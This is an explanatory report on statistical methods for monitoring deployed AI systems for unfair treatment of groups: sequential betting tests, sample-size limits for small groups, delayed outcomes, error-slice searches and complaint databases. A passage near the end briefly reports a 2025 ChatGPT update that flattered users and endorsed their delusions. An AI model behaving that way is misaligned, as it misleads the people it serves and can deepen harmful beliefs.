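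A CUSUM chart that runs for long enough will eventually give a false alarm. A sequential test, which an auditor can check after every new observation without raising the overall risk of a false alarm, offers a stronger guarantee. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, build one around an imaginary sceptic who bets that the model is unfair. The sceptic starts with a notional stake of 1 and bets on one pair of people at a time, one from each group:

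K_t = K_{t−1} × [1 + λ_t × (B_t − A_t)]

K_t is the stake after pair t. A_t and B_t are the model's outputs for the two people, here 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. λ_t is the size and direction of the bet, and it can depend on earlier pairs but not on the current one. A positive λ_t is a bet that the model refuses group B more often. In practice, an algorithm adjusts λ_t as results come in, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5.

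Suppose λ stays at 0.5 and both applicants in every pair are reliable. The stake grows by 50% when the model refuses only the applicant from B, shrinks by 50% when it refuses only the applicant from A, and otherwise stays the same.

| Pair | A's applicant | B's applicant | Stake multiplied by | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approved | refused | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | approved | approved | 1 | 1.50 |
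| 3 | approved | refused | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | refused | approved | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | approved | refused | 1.5 | 1.69 |

The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. If α is 5%, the threshold is 20. The stake would pass 20 after, for example, 11 pairs in which the model refused only B's applicant and two in which it refused only A's, since 1.5¹¹ × 0.5² is 21.6. At the false positive rates in the earlier lending example, 12.5% and 33.3%, reaching the threshold takes roughly 50 pairs on average.

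The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, a 1939 result about fair games. If the model treats both groups alike, B_t − A_t averages zero, so no choice of λ gives the sceptic an expected profit. If the sceptic stops as soon as the stake reaches 20, the average final stake therefore can't exceed the starting stake of 1. Because the stake is never negative, that average would be above 1 if more than 5% of games reached 20. So a fair model has at most a 5% chance of ever setting off the alarm, however often the auditor looks.

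The test can also handle several groups. Ten groups need nine comparisons, and raising the threshold from 20 to 180 keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. Because the stake grows by multiplication, reaching the higher threshold takes less than twice as long.

Chugg and colleagues tested the method on credit card defaults, US census records and synthetic health insurance data. The models' average predictions differed between groups by 3.4, 9 and about 6 percentage points, respectively. They compared the method with repeated permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels many times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one. On the credit and census data, they ran each test 300 times on the unfair model and on a version adjusted to have no gap.

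Repeated permutation tests without correction were occasionally faster than betting, but only in settings where they raised a false alarm on the fair model more than half the time. When the permitted error was halved with each new batch of data, the tests no longer had this problem, but they were slow. Betting kept to its permitted error rate and almost always gave the quickest alarm for a given rate of false alarms. It also kept to that permitted rate when a fair model was replaced by an unfair one after 400 steps, while the corrected permutation tests sometimes exceeded 10%. Chugg and colleagues did not test a well-tuned CUSUM chart, so the comparison doesn't show that betting beats one.

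If a model has been fair for years, a CUSUM chart may well detect a change sooner than a betting test. The chart's total never falls below zero, so good years don't delay a later alarm. In a betting test, the stake can shrink from 1 to 0.1 during those years, and it must then grow 200-fold instead of 20-fold to reach the alarm threshold of 20. An organisation can start a new betting test each quarter, but keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% a year leaves 1.25% for each test, which raises the threshold to 80.

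### What continuous checking costs

Organisations often want an estimate of the error rate with a margin around it, as well as an alarm. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give margins for an unchanging rate under two guarantees. The first holds at any one moment chosen in advance:

√[ln(2/δ) ÷ 2t]

The second holds at every moment at once:

√[1.1 × (2 ln(π ln t ÷ √6) + ln(2/δ)) ÷ t]

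Here t is the number of observations and δ is the permitted chance of error. With 1,000 observations and δ = 5%, the margins are 4.3 and 9.4 percentage points. The second margin allows staff to look at any time, but under these formulas it takes about 5,000 observations to shrink to 4.3 points, five times as many as the first. The narrower margin is fine for an annual report, but on a dashboard that staff watch every day, it will almost certainly be wrong at some point if the monitor runs for long enough.

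Both formulas assume that the rate stays constant. Cano and colleagues show that no monitor can give such guarantees without assuming something about how a system changes. For example, if a rate of zero might jump to 100% at an unknown future date, no amount of past data can establish its long-run average.

A monitor may need too many observations to be practical, but computing power is rarely the obstacle. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors for a simulated bank and a simulated college that took an average of 13 to 54 millionths of a second to update. But when they hid most of the bank's internal states from the monitor and used a cautious assumption about how fast the process settles, shrinking the margin on the approval gap from 100 points to 10 would have taken about a trillion observations.

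### The small-group problem

Better statistics can't make up for a shortage of people. To detect a rise in an error rate from p₁ to p₂ by comparing two samples of equal size, each sample needs about this many cases:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a false positive rate that rises from 10% to 15%, the formula gives about 680, so a lender needs about 680 reliable applicants from before the change and 680 from after it. Other applicants don't count towards these totals.

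| Rise in false positive rate | Cases needed in each sample | Wait at 20 cases a week | Wait at 500 cases a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 12% | 3,830 | 192 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 10% to 15% | 680 | 34 weeks | under 2 weeks |
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 10 weeks | under 1 week |
| 10% to 30% | 60 | 3 weeks | under 1 week |

A change that shows up within two weeks in a large group takes about 34 weeks to show up in a group that supplies 20 cases a week. During those weeks, the model wrongly refuses about 102 reliable applicants from the small group instead of 68. Betting tests are also slow for small groups. If the rates in two groups are 10% and 15%, a sceptic who knew the best value of λ from the start would still need about 520 pairs on average, or 26 weeks. A real test takes longer because it has to estimate λ from the data.

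When a test finds no significant disparity for a small group, that may be very weak evidence that no disparity exists. In simulations by Roy and colleagues, error rates differed between age groups by an average of 11 percentage points, yet the difference was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest age group had only about 30 patients with the disease, so the test could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. For combinations of race and insurance status, the smallest group had three such patients, and the smallest detectable gap was above 100 points, which is larger than any gap can be. Roy and colleagues recommend publishing the smallest detectable gap next to every result, which takes almost no effort and makes it harder to present a lack of data as evidence of fairness.

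An organisation can also try to get more cases per group by pooling small groups, or by pooling data on the same group from several sites. Suppose the group with 20 cases a week is pooled with another that has 80. If the false positive rate rises from 10% to 15% in both, the wait to detect it falls from 34 weeks to about seven. But if the rate rises only in the smaller group, the pooled rate goes from 10% to 11%, which takes about 147 weeks to detect. Pooling therefore helps when the same cause, such as a faulty data feed, affects both groups, but it can hide a problem that only one of them has.

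A longer window collects more cases from the group, but it delays the alarm and mixes old results with new. If the rate rises from 10% to 15% halfway through a six-month window, the average for the whole window is 12.5%. Using both a short window and a long one catches sudden jumps and slow changes, but it requires more tests, so each test needs a stricter limit.

Oversampling means checking a larger share of the small group's cases. A hospital might have doctors review every case from a small group and one in ten from everyone else. This works only if some of the group's cases would otherwise go unreviewed. It also takes up reviewers' time, and when a review burdens the person reviewed, as a welfare investigation does, more of that burden falls on the group the monitor is meant to protect. To estimate a rate for the whole population, the organisation must give each oversampled case less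 weight. Chugg and colleagues weighted cases this way in an experiment that drew up to 70% of its cases from one of four regions. The alarm came later than with even sampling, but the error guarantee held.

When experts can review only a small number of decisions, predictions from another model can make the estimated error rate more precise. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) builds on a method that combines a few reliable labels with many cheap AI predictions. For example, an AI reviewer might judge that 14% of 5,000 decisions were wrong. If people find an error rate 3 percentage points higher than the AI did in the 200 cases both checked, the corrected estimate is 17%. Its margin of error is narrower than that of an estimate from the 200 cases alone, provided the AI reviewer is reasonably accurate. The correction may differ between groups, so each group still needs its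 own human-checked cases.

### When outcomes arrive late

All these calculations count only cases whose outcome is known, and outcomes can take years. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) replayed court records scored by COMPAS as if they were arriving live, to test whether a monitor could have raised an alarm earlier than a retrospective investigation. A high-risk label counts as a false positive only once the person has gone two years without reoffending. If a small group takes 34 weeks to supply enough cases, the evidence won't be complete until more than two and a half years after the change.

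Using only the outcomes known so far would be quicker but misleading. Reoffending can be recorded after a month, but confirming that someone has not reoffended takes the full two years, so the early results contain too many reoffenders. Early loan results likewise contain too many defaults, because some borrowers default early and full repayment comes last. A fair comparison uses only people whose whole follow-up period has passed, so it describes the model as it was when it scored them. A lender can shorten the wait by tracking an earlier sign, such as a missed payment in the first three months, if it checks that the sign predicts default equally well in each group.

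Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether applicants whom a lender refused would have repaid. In medicine, a correct warning can look like a false alarm because doctors acted on it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that patients can take preventive drugs. The more infections the drugs prevent, the more of the model's correct warnings look like false alarms.

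Group labels can also arrive late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* (2025) found delays in recording demographic information for nearly three in four patients in a US-wide health dataset. The delays varied by race and sometimes distorted the measured disparities. A monitor that runs soon after treatment may therefore compare groups with many members missing, and the measured gap can change once their demographic information is recorded.

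An organisation can still monitor a good deal while it waits for outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a gap in approval rates doesn't depend on outcomes, so a lender can calculate it the same day. The lender can also track each group's scores, the share of missing data in its applications, and how often staff overrule the model. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for testing separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has worsened, because either can happen without the other. A lender's approval gap may widen only because its advertising reached different applicants. In the earlier example of the factory closure, performance worsens even though the applications stay the same.

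How often people agree with the model is another early signal, but an ambiguous one. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using a CUSUM chart to track how often clinicians in random audits disagree with an AI system that grades other clinical software. More disagreement may mean that the grader, the software it grades or the patients have changed. Less disagreement can also be a bad sign. At one of the two sites in the X-ray study, readers accepted the software's findings more often as the weeks went by, and Luis and colleagues suspect that they were starting to rely on it too much.

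### Statistical and practical significance

A significance test shows only whether chance could easily explain a gap, and the result depends heavily on the number of cases. If a model wrongly refuses 10.0% of reliable applicants in one group and 10.2% in another, the difference is significant with 500,000 reliable applicants in each group, although few people would call the model unfair because of it. If the model wrongly refuses six of 30 reliable applicants in a small group, its rate there is 20%, twice the 10% in the large group. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9.5% to 37%, so the true rate could be the same as the large group's. An organisation that acts only on significant results will tend to fix trivial gaps in large groups and ignore serious ones in small groups.

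It is better to decide beforehand how large a gap is tolerable, as a lender must when it sets an alarm threshold, and then compare the whole confidence interval with that limit. If the interval lies entirely above the limit, there is good evidence of a gap that matters. If it lies entirely below, the gap is acceptable even when it is statistically significant. If the interval includes the limit, the organisation doesn't yet know whether the gap is tolerable. When this happens for a small group with a high estimated gap, there is reason to collect more cases or to read the individual files, which can reveal a fault long before there is enough data to settle the question statistically.

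Betting tests can include the tolerance directly. Chugg and colleagues subtract it from the difference between the two outputs before each bet, so that the sceptic profits only if the real gap is larger than the tolerance. They split the stake between two games, one for each direction, and double the threshold. A tolerance makes the test slower, because the wait depends on how far the gap exceeds it. If the real gap is 5 points and the tolerance is 3, the excess is only 2 points, and the test needs roughly six times as many cases as a test for any gap. If the tolerance is just below the gap that would cause real concern, detecting that gap in a small group can therefore take years. The organisation should calculate this wait before it chooses a tolerance.

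## How are harmed groups found when nobody listed them?

Significance tests and control charts compare groups that somebody chose in advance. A model can also fail people whom nobody thought to compare, such as self-employed women under 30, or people who recently changed their surname. An organisation can look for these groups by searching its records for combinations of features with unusually high error rates. It can also collect complaints and check whether some groups complain at a higher rate than others.

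### Searching the records

An error slice is a subgroup in which a model does clearly worse than it does overall. *GH-ESD* (2025), a paper on image models, gives the traditional definition, in which a slice's average error exceeds the overall average by more than a fixed threshold. If a lender's model wrongly refuses 10% of reliable applicants and the threshold is 5 percentage points, every subgroup with a wrongful refusal rate above 15% counts as a slice. A fixed threshold is sensitive to noise, because chance can easily move a subgroup from 14.9% to 15.1%.

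A search program can start with groups defined by a single feature, such as renters or people under 30, and then combine features. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) describes two well-known tools, SliceFinder and its faster successor, SliceLine. SliceFinder looks for groups, called slices, that have a large and statistically significant gap and that a person can describe in a few conditions. It can divide everyone into separate groups with a decision tree, or work through the combinations one level at a time, which takes longer but can find overlapping slices.

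The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of features. Suppose a lender has 10,000 records with ten features, and each feature has five possible values. A slice fixes each feature at one of its five values or leaves it open, so there are 6¹⁰ − 1 possible slices, or about 60 million.

| Conditions in the slice | Possible slices | Average cases per slice | Expected false alarms at the 5% level |
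|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| Two | 1,125 | 400 | 56 |
| Three | 15,000 | 80 | 750 |
| Any number | 60 million | – | 3 million |

Search tools therefore limit how many conditions can define a slice and discard slices with too few people. After discarding a small slice, a tool can also skip every narrower slice within it, because adding a condition never makes a slice larger.

These limits make the search fast enough, but the worst of several thousand slices will look bad even if the model treats everyone alike. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) reports that, in tests of language models, SliceLine found a slice with three conditions and a 95% error rate. The paper treats such slices as candidates and warns that a long combination does not show that each condition contributes to the errors. A lender can search one month's records and then test the five worst slices on the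 next month's, correcting for five tests instead of thousands.

### What FairTree adds

SliceLine needs categories, so an analyst has to cut a feature such as age into bands first. If a model treats applicants under 25 badly, a band from 20 to 29 mixes them with people it treats well, and the problem looks smaller than it is. FairTree, which Debelak adapted from methods for checking whether exam questions are fair, doesn't need bands. It sorts people by age and keeps a running total of how far each prediction error departs from the average error:

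W = (sum of departures so far) ÷ (s × √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the errors and n is the number of people. If age makes no difference, W stays fairly close to zero. If the model overestimates young people's risk, W rises while the program processes them and falls afterwards, so the peak marks the age at which the model's treatment of people changes.

Suppose 400 applicants have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the errors of the youngest 100 average 0.3 above the overall mean. After the program has gone through those 100, the sum is 30 and W is 30 ÷ (0.5 × 20), or 3. The test covers every possible age limit at once, and chance alone pushes W beyond 1.358 in either direction only 5% of the time, so a value of 3 is strong evidence of a problem.

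FairTree runs the test on each feature, correcting for the number of features. It splits the people at the strongest break and repeats the process within each part until it finds no more significant differences. The branches of the resulting tree describe the groups, such as people under 25 who work long hours.

A second running total, which uses squared errors, separates bias from variance. In this statistical sense, an essay-marking model is biased against non-native speakers if it consistently marks their essays too low. It has high variance for them if it marks some essays accurately and others almost arbitrarily. Debelak suggests changing how the model learns if the problem is bias, and collecting more or better data on the group if it is variance.

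Debelak tested two versions of FairTree in simulations of essay marking. The better one rarely raised false alarms. In samples of 500 essays, it detected an average gap of 0.25 marks in 91% of runs when the affected group had 100 members, but in only 32% when the group had 50. For a group of 50 with a gap of 0.5 marks, it identified the right feature in 93% of runs, compared with 5% for SliceLine. In every run, it also found a penalty that affected only boys writing on one topic, while SliceLine found that penalty in about half.

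These results make FairTree look somewhat better than it is. SliceLine is designed to rank the worst slices, not to test their statistical significance, and its results depended heavily on a threshold that Debelak had to tune. The simulated essays also had at most six recorded features, while a lender may record dozens.

A test on US census data shows that using bands can make fault detection less accurate. Debelak took a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, added a constant error for everyone under 25, and added random noise for everyone who worked more than 55 hours a week. FairTree detected both faults. With ages and hours in bands of ten, it put the age break at 35 instead of 25. SliceLine missed both faults and reported men as the problem group. Even without bands, the better version of FairTree diagnosed each fault as a mixture of bias and variance. The other version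 classified both correctly but took 26 seconds instead of 0.02.

FairTree can also identify the wrong feature as the cause of a bias. In one simulation, the model penalised essays on a certain topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. The better version of FairTree always raised an alarm, but it identified the correct cause in only 66% of runs. FairTree can miss harms that cancel out, because it checks one feature at a time before splitting. Suppose a model marks young women and older men too low, and young men and older women too high by the same amount. If the four groups are equally large, the average error is the same for both sexes and both age groups, so FairTree finds no difference to split on.

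### What the records leave out

A search can only combine features that the organisation has recorded. If a lender's form doesn't ask about disability, a search of the form's data can't identify deaf applicants as a group.

Researchers have developed ways to find unlisted groups in images and text. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses models that base their predictions on human-readable concepts, so it can describe a group of failures as "dark skin" even if the data has no column for skin colour. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, studied a model that judges whether comments are toxic. Their software picks out errors that probably belong together, and a human annotator checks whether they share a pattern. For several groups of errors, this worked well with 2–10% of the labels that a full check would need. Both approaches work only if the image or text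 contains the relevant feature, and a loan application made up of 20 numbers may contain no trace of a disability.

A search also can't count wrongful refusals, because a lender's records don't show which refused applicants would have repaid. An applicant may have good reason to think a refusal was wrong, and can explain that reason to the lender in a complaint.

### Complaints as data

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a database of complaints about a single system, in which people state their demographic details when they report a bad experience. A test then flags a group when there is strong evidence that its share of the complaints is more than β times its share of everyone who could have complained, such as all loan applicants. If women over 65 make up 10% of applicants and β is 1.5, the test flags them when there is strong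 evidence that they send more than 15% of the complaints.

The administrator doesn't have to verify individual complaints or know the outcomes of people who don't complain. The groups can overlap, and a program can generate them from every combination of sex, race and age, so nobody has to suspect a particular group beforehand. The approach can flag a group only if the form asks for the features that define it, a weakness it shares with a search of the records.

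A large share of complaints doesn't prove a large share of harm, since some groups may complain more readily. The derivation shows how much this matters. Let G be the group, R the event that a person reports and Y the event that the system harms them. By Bayes' rule:

P(G | R) ÷ P(G) = P(R | G) ÷ P(R)

The left side is the group's share of reports divided by its share of the population. If that ratio is at least β, members of the group report at least β times as often as the average person. Next, let ρ be the number of reports per harmed person in the whole population, P(R) ÷ P(Y), and let ρ_G be the same ratio within the group. Replacing each reporting rate with the rate of harm times the reports per harmed person, and rearranging, gives the group's relative risk:

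P(Y | G) ÷ P(Y) = [P(R | G) ÷ P(R)] ÷ [ρ_G ÷ ρ] ≥ β ÷ b

Here b is the largest factor by which the group over-reports, so ρ_G is at most b times ρ. If a group has 1.75 times its expected share of complaints and over-reports by at most 25% (b = 1.25), its risk of harm is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

For example, 10,000 people apply for loans, 1,000 of them from group G, and the model wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants. The lender receives 400 complaints, or 0.4 per wrongful refusal, and 70 of them come from G. G therefore makes up 10% of the applicants but sends 17.5% of the complaints, a ratio of 1.75. If G's members send 0.5 complaints per wrongful refusal, 25% more than average, their 70 complaints correspond to 140 wrongful refusals. Their risk of wrongful refusal is then 14%, compared with 10% for all applicants and about 9.6% for applicants outside G. This makes G's risk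 nearly 1.5 times that of the other applicants.

Dai and colleagues also derive a minimum for the absolute rate of harm:

P(Y | G) ≥ (β − F) ÷ (T − F)

T is how often harmed members of the group complain, and F is how often unharmed members do, each as a multiple of the average complaint rate. In the paper's example, β = 1.5, T = 2 and F = 1, so the system harms at least half the group. But this minimum is very sensitive to T. In the loan example, 4% of all applicants complain and 50% of G's harmed members do, so T is 12.5. With β at 1.75 and F at zero, the system harms at least 14% of the group. T can't be determined from complaints alone, so the relative risk is usually the safer figure to use.

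### Testing many groups at once

The most practical version in the paper is another betting test, which the administrator can check after every complaint. Each group has its own stake, which each new complaint multiplies by

1 + λ × (X − β × m)

X is 1 if the complaint comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, m is the group's share of the population, and λ is the size of the bet. If m is 10%, β is 2 and λ is 0.5, a complaint from the group multiplies the stake by 1.4 and any other complaint multiplies it by 0.9. When 20% of complaints come from the group, the average multiplier is 1, so the stake does not grow on average.

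Dai and colleagues use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 10% risk of a false alarm by the number of groups. To trigger an alarm, the stake must then reach 10 if there is one group, 290 for any one of 29 groups, or 1,150 for any one of 115. Because the stake grows by multiplication, going from one group to 115 requires only about three times as much evidence. In the vaccine data, the correction delayed the alarm only slightly.

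### Vaccine reports

The US government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of side effects from patients, doctors and manufacturers. Dai and colleagues replayed its reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after covid vaccination. They divided people by age and sex into 29 groups and estimated each group's share of vaccinated people from national figures.

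When the betting test required twice the expected share of reports (β = 2), it flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Requiring three times the expected share delayed the first alarm only to 5 April, after 80 reports. The studies that confirmed young men as the worst affected group came out later in 2021 and in 2022. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the reports into 100 random orders, the test raised an alarm within 100 reports in about 80 of them.

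This is a good result for a rare side effect, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers already knew to look at myocarditis, so the test only had to find the affected group. The law requires doctors and manufacturers to report some side effects, whereas nobody has to report an unfair loan refusal. VAERS reports don't include race, so the test could not have found a racial group.

### Simulated mortgage complaints

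The second experiment is closer to the decisions AI systems make. In 2021 the news organisation The Markup found racial disparities in US mortgage approvals, even after accounting for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues used the same data, from 2019, but limited it to 183,000 applicants at three large lenders and formed 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. This measure is approximate, because a lender can have other reasons to refuse such an applicant, including a poor credit history.

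Nobody had collected complaints about these decisions, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first, refused applicants with healthy finances complain 90% of the time and those with the worst finances 10% of the time. In the second, every refused applicant complains. The third reverses the first, so applicants with the worst finances complain most. The table gives averages for the betting test over 100 random orders of the complaints.

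| Who complains | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of first group flagged | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of first group flagged | Largest actual b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 | 1.4 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 | 2.3 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 | 2.7 |

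In the slowest case, one of the 100 runs had not raised an alarm after 40,000 complaints. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of complaints needed by 11 to 26. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and then retesting the same complaints at higher values, which the method allows, to see how severe the problem is.

The test raised alarms soonest when the complaints were least informative, because groups with many struggling applicants then sent a large share of the complaints. Even so, the first group flagged was usually one that did suffer more harm. This result is better than the mathematical guarantee. With the actual values of b, only one of the six combinations in the table has a guaranteed minimum relative risk above 1 (1.8 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.3). A real administrator would not know b and could not check whether the flagged groups had actually suffered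 more harm.

A quicker but less rigorous test in the same paper can flag groups that face little added risk. With β at 1.6 and mostly poor-finance complainants, it raised an alarm after 271 complaints on average, but the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

### Unequal willingness to complain

The simulated applicants complained far more often than real people do. The EU's rights agency, FRA, found that only 6% of Muslims who had experienced discrimination reported it or made a complaint in the year before its survey. Most of those who stayed silent thought that nothing would change. Belga News Agency's *Two thirds of LGBTIQ+ people faced humiliation, ridicule or threats at school* gives a figure of one in ten for LGBTIQ people, from another FRA survey. These surveys cover discrimination in general, and victims of a faulty model may be even less likely to complain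 because they have less evidence that they were treated unfairly. If 6% of refused applicants complained, it would take about 10,600 refusals to collect 638 complaints, and about 274,000, more than all the applicants in the mortgage data, to collect 16,425.

If everyone reports harm at the same low rate, the test is only slower. Unequal rates are a bigger problem. If a model harms a group at twice the average rate but its members are half as likely as average to report it, their share of complaints matches their share of the population and the test never flags them. If they are a third as likely to report it, the model would have to harm them at 3.6 times the average rate to reach a β of 1.2. An investigation can clear up a false alarm caused by over-reporting, but under-reporting leaves no sign that an investigation is needed.

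Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found large differences of this kind in reports of fallen trees, broken streets and similar problems in New York and Chicago. Few reports from a neighbourhood could mean few problems or few people who report them. Their solution uses duplicate reports. The first report shows that a problem exists, and the number of further reports before the city responds shows how readily local people report it:

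reporting rate = further reports ÷ days between the first report and the response

Suppose one neighbourhood sends 30 further reports over a combined 100 days of waiting, and another sends 10 over the same length of time, giving rates of 0.3 and 0.1 a day. If people report at a steady rate, the first report of a new problem takes about 3.3 days in one neighbourhood and 10 days in the other. The real difference between downtown Manhattan and Queens was also about threefold, after allowing for the type of problem. In New York, areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents tended to report faster. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes later work on 9.6 million New York reports that also found higher reporting rates in richer neighbourhoods.

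The city's parks department is using these estimates in its decisions, so an organisation that can measure under-reporting can correct for it. But the method works for a fallen tree because many people walk past it, while a loan refusal usually has only one witness. A lender could instead contact a random sample of refused applicants from each group, ask whether they thought the decision was wrong and whether they complained, and use the answers to estimate b.

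People can also flood a complaint system. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2026) received about 352,400 complaints in 2019 and 1.66 million in 2023. In 2025 it received more than 6.6 million (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB received 6.6M consumer complaints in 2025*, 2026). The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the bureau attributes the surge partly to credit repair companies, language models and AI agents. If a credit repair company files thousands of complaints for customers who mostly belong to one group, that group's share of complaints rises even without any new harm. The standard form of the test also assumes that complaints are independent of each other, and these are not.

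Filters against mass complaints can make under-reporting worse. WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that the CFPB has described its system as "overwhelmed by fictitious claims". Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* mentions a consumer group's worry that blocking repeated complaints from one internet address would shut out people who use library computers. These people are likely to be poorer than average, so the filter could hide the groups whose complaints are most needed.

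### Population shares, small groups and unseen decisions

The test also requires knowing each group's share of the population. If a group sends 18% of complaints and the lender believes it makes up 10% of applicants, the ratio is 1.8. If a recent advertising campaign has raised the true share to 15%, the ratio is only 1.2. An outside organisation running the database may not have access to the list of applicants, and if a lender infers race from names and addresses, errors in those inferences will affect its estimates of the shares. In the vaccine experiment, the researchers had to estimate the share of young men by multiplying the share of young people by the share of men. Dai and colleagues note that the test can accommodate shares that change over time, but someone still has to measure them.

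When two groups are equally over-represented among complaints, the test tends to flag the larger one first. Suppose one group makes up 20% of applicants and another 2%, and both send 1.8 times their share of complaints. With 115 groups, β at 1.2 and the best possible bet from the start, it takes about 200 complaints to flag the larger group and about 2,600 to flag the smaller one. The administrator should therefore keep the test running after the first alarm. Otherwise, the smallest groups, which are also the hardest to find in the records, will rarely be flagged.

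People can't complain about a decision they don't know about. A welfare applicant may learn of an investigation but not that a model triggered it, and someone who never sees a housing advert has nothing to report. A letter telling people that a model took part in a decision and how to complain would help the welfare applicant, but not the person who never saw the advert. To find harm from unseen decisions, the operator has to examine its own records or run tests.

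### Does anyone run such a database?

No operator of an AI system appears to run a public database of this kind in 2026. Dai, Raji and colleagues wrote in a June 2026 update to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) that, to their knowledge, such databases were not in mainstream use. Their definition requires individual reports about a specific system, regular analysis of all the reports together, and action when the analysis shows a problem. A company could meet this definition without making its database public, but outsiders could not then check what it found or whether it acted.

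Existing schemes meet only part of that definition. The AI Incident Database accepts public submissions, but it catalogues news events involving any AI system, such as a recent case of a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman and her partners. China's internet regulator opened a channel in June 2026 for public reports about AI applications, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办举报中心开设“涉AI应用乱象举报专区”* (2026). The channel covers 14 types of problem, and the examples in the announcement include unlabelled AI content and harm to minors but not discrimination. In the EU, companies must report some serious incidents, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that no authority has to pool or publish the reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adds that voluntary initiatives do most of the reporting.

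Complaints on social media sometimes reveal harms that nobody was monitoring for. In April 2025 users complained online that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them and endorse their delusions, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after the complaints began. That worked because the problem affected many kinds of users and produced examples that people wanted to share. A fault that affects only a small group may never attract enough attention. Mozilla gathered complaints more deliberately with RegretsReporter, a browser extension that volunteers used to report YouTube recommendations they regretted seeing. Mozilla found that people who don't speak English were the worst affected, but YouTube never said whether it changed its algorithm as a result.

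The closest documented case inside an organisation is a US hospital system that let doctors comment on notes written by an AI scribe, a program that listens to appointments and drafts the record. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors. Doctors left written comments on only 467 of these appointments, or 0.93%. 415 doctors never commented, and one wrote 151 comments, nearly a third of the total. All the complaints in a category about sleep medicine seemed to come from one specialist. Doctors can correct an error without leaving a comment, so the lack of comments from those 415 is weak evidence of how well the scribe worked for them.

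Patients could not comment through this channel, although they bear the consequences of a wrong note. Still, 61 comments were about wording and references to patients, including misspelled names and wrong pronouns. These errors suggest problems for patients with unfamiliar names and transgender patients, two groups that a form recording only age, sex and race would not have identified. An administrator who reads the text of complaints can notice such a group after a handful of reports, add the missing question to the form, and start measuring.

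## How are chat assistants checked for unequal treatment?

A doctor can spot a wrong name in an AI scribe's note and report it, but someone who asks a chat assistant for career advice can't see what it would have told somebody else. The advice may look sensible even if the assistant treats people unequally. Complaints therefore reveal little about this kind of disparity, so the provider has to look for it.

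Most of the methods for checking a loan model are hard to apply to a chat assistant. A loan model makes one kind of decision, and the lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid. An assistant writes stories, corrects code and explains medical symptoms, so it has no approval rate to compare between groups, and most of its answers can't be scored against a correct one. It can also answer the same request differently each time, so one unequal pair of answers doesn't prove unequal treatment. The provider often doesn't know who is asking. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. Models also change quickly, as Facchini found when repeating an audit after a year.

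### The same request under different names

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI studied first-person fairness, meaning fairness towards the person using the chatbot. They asked whether ChatGPT would give users named Mary and John different answers to the same question. Much of the research on bias in language models instead concerns people whom a model judges, such as applicants whose CVs it ranks.

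The researchers started with 1.1 million English requests that paying ChatGPT users had sent in late 2023 and early January 2024, and removed personal details. A language model helped them define 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. They replayed the first message of each chat as if the user had a name typical of women or men, or of one of four racial groups, and generated new answers. They couldn't replay whole conversations, because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next.

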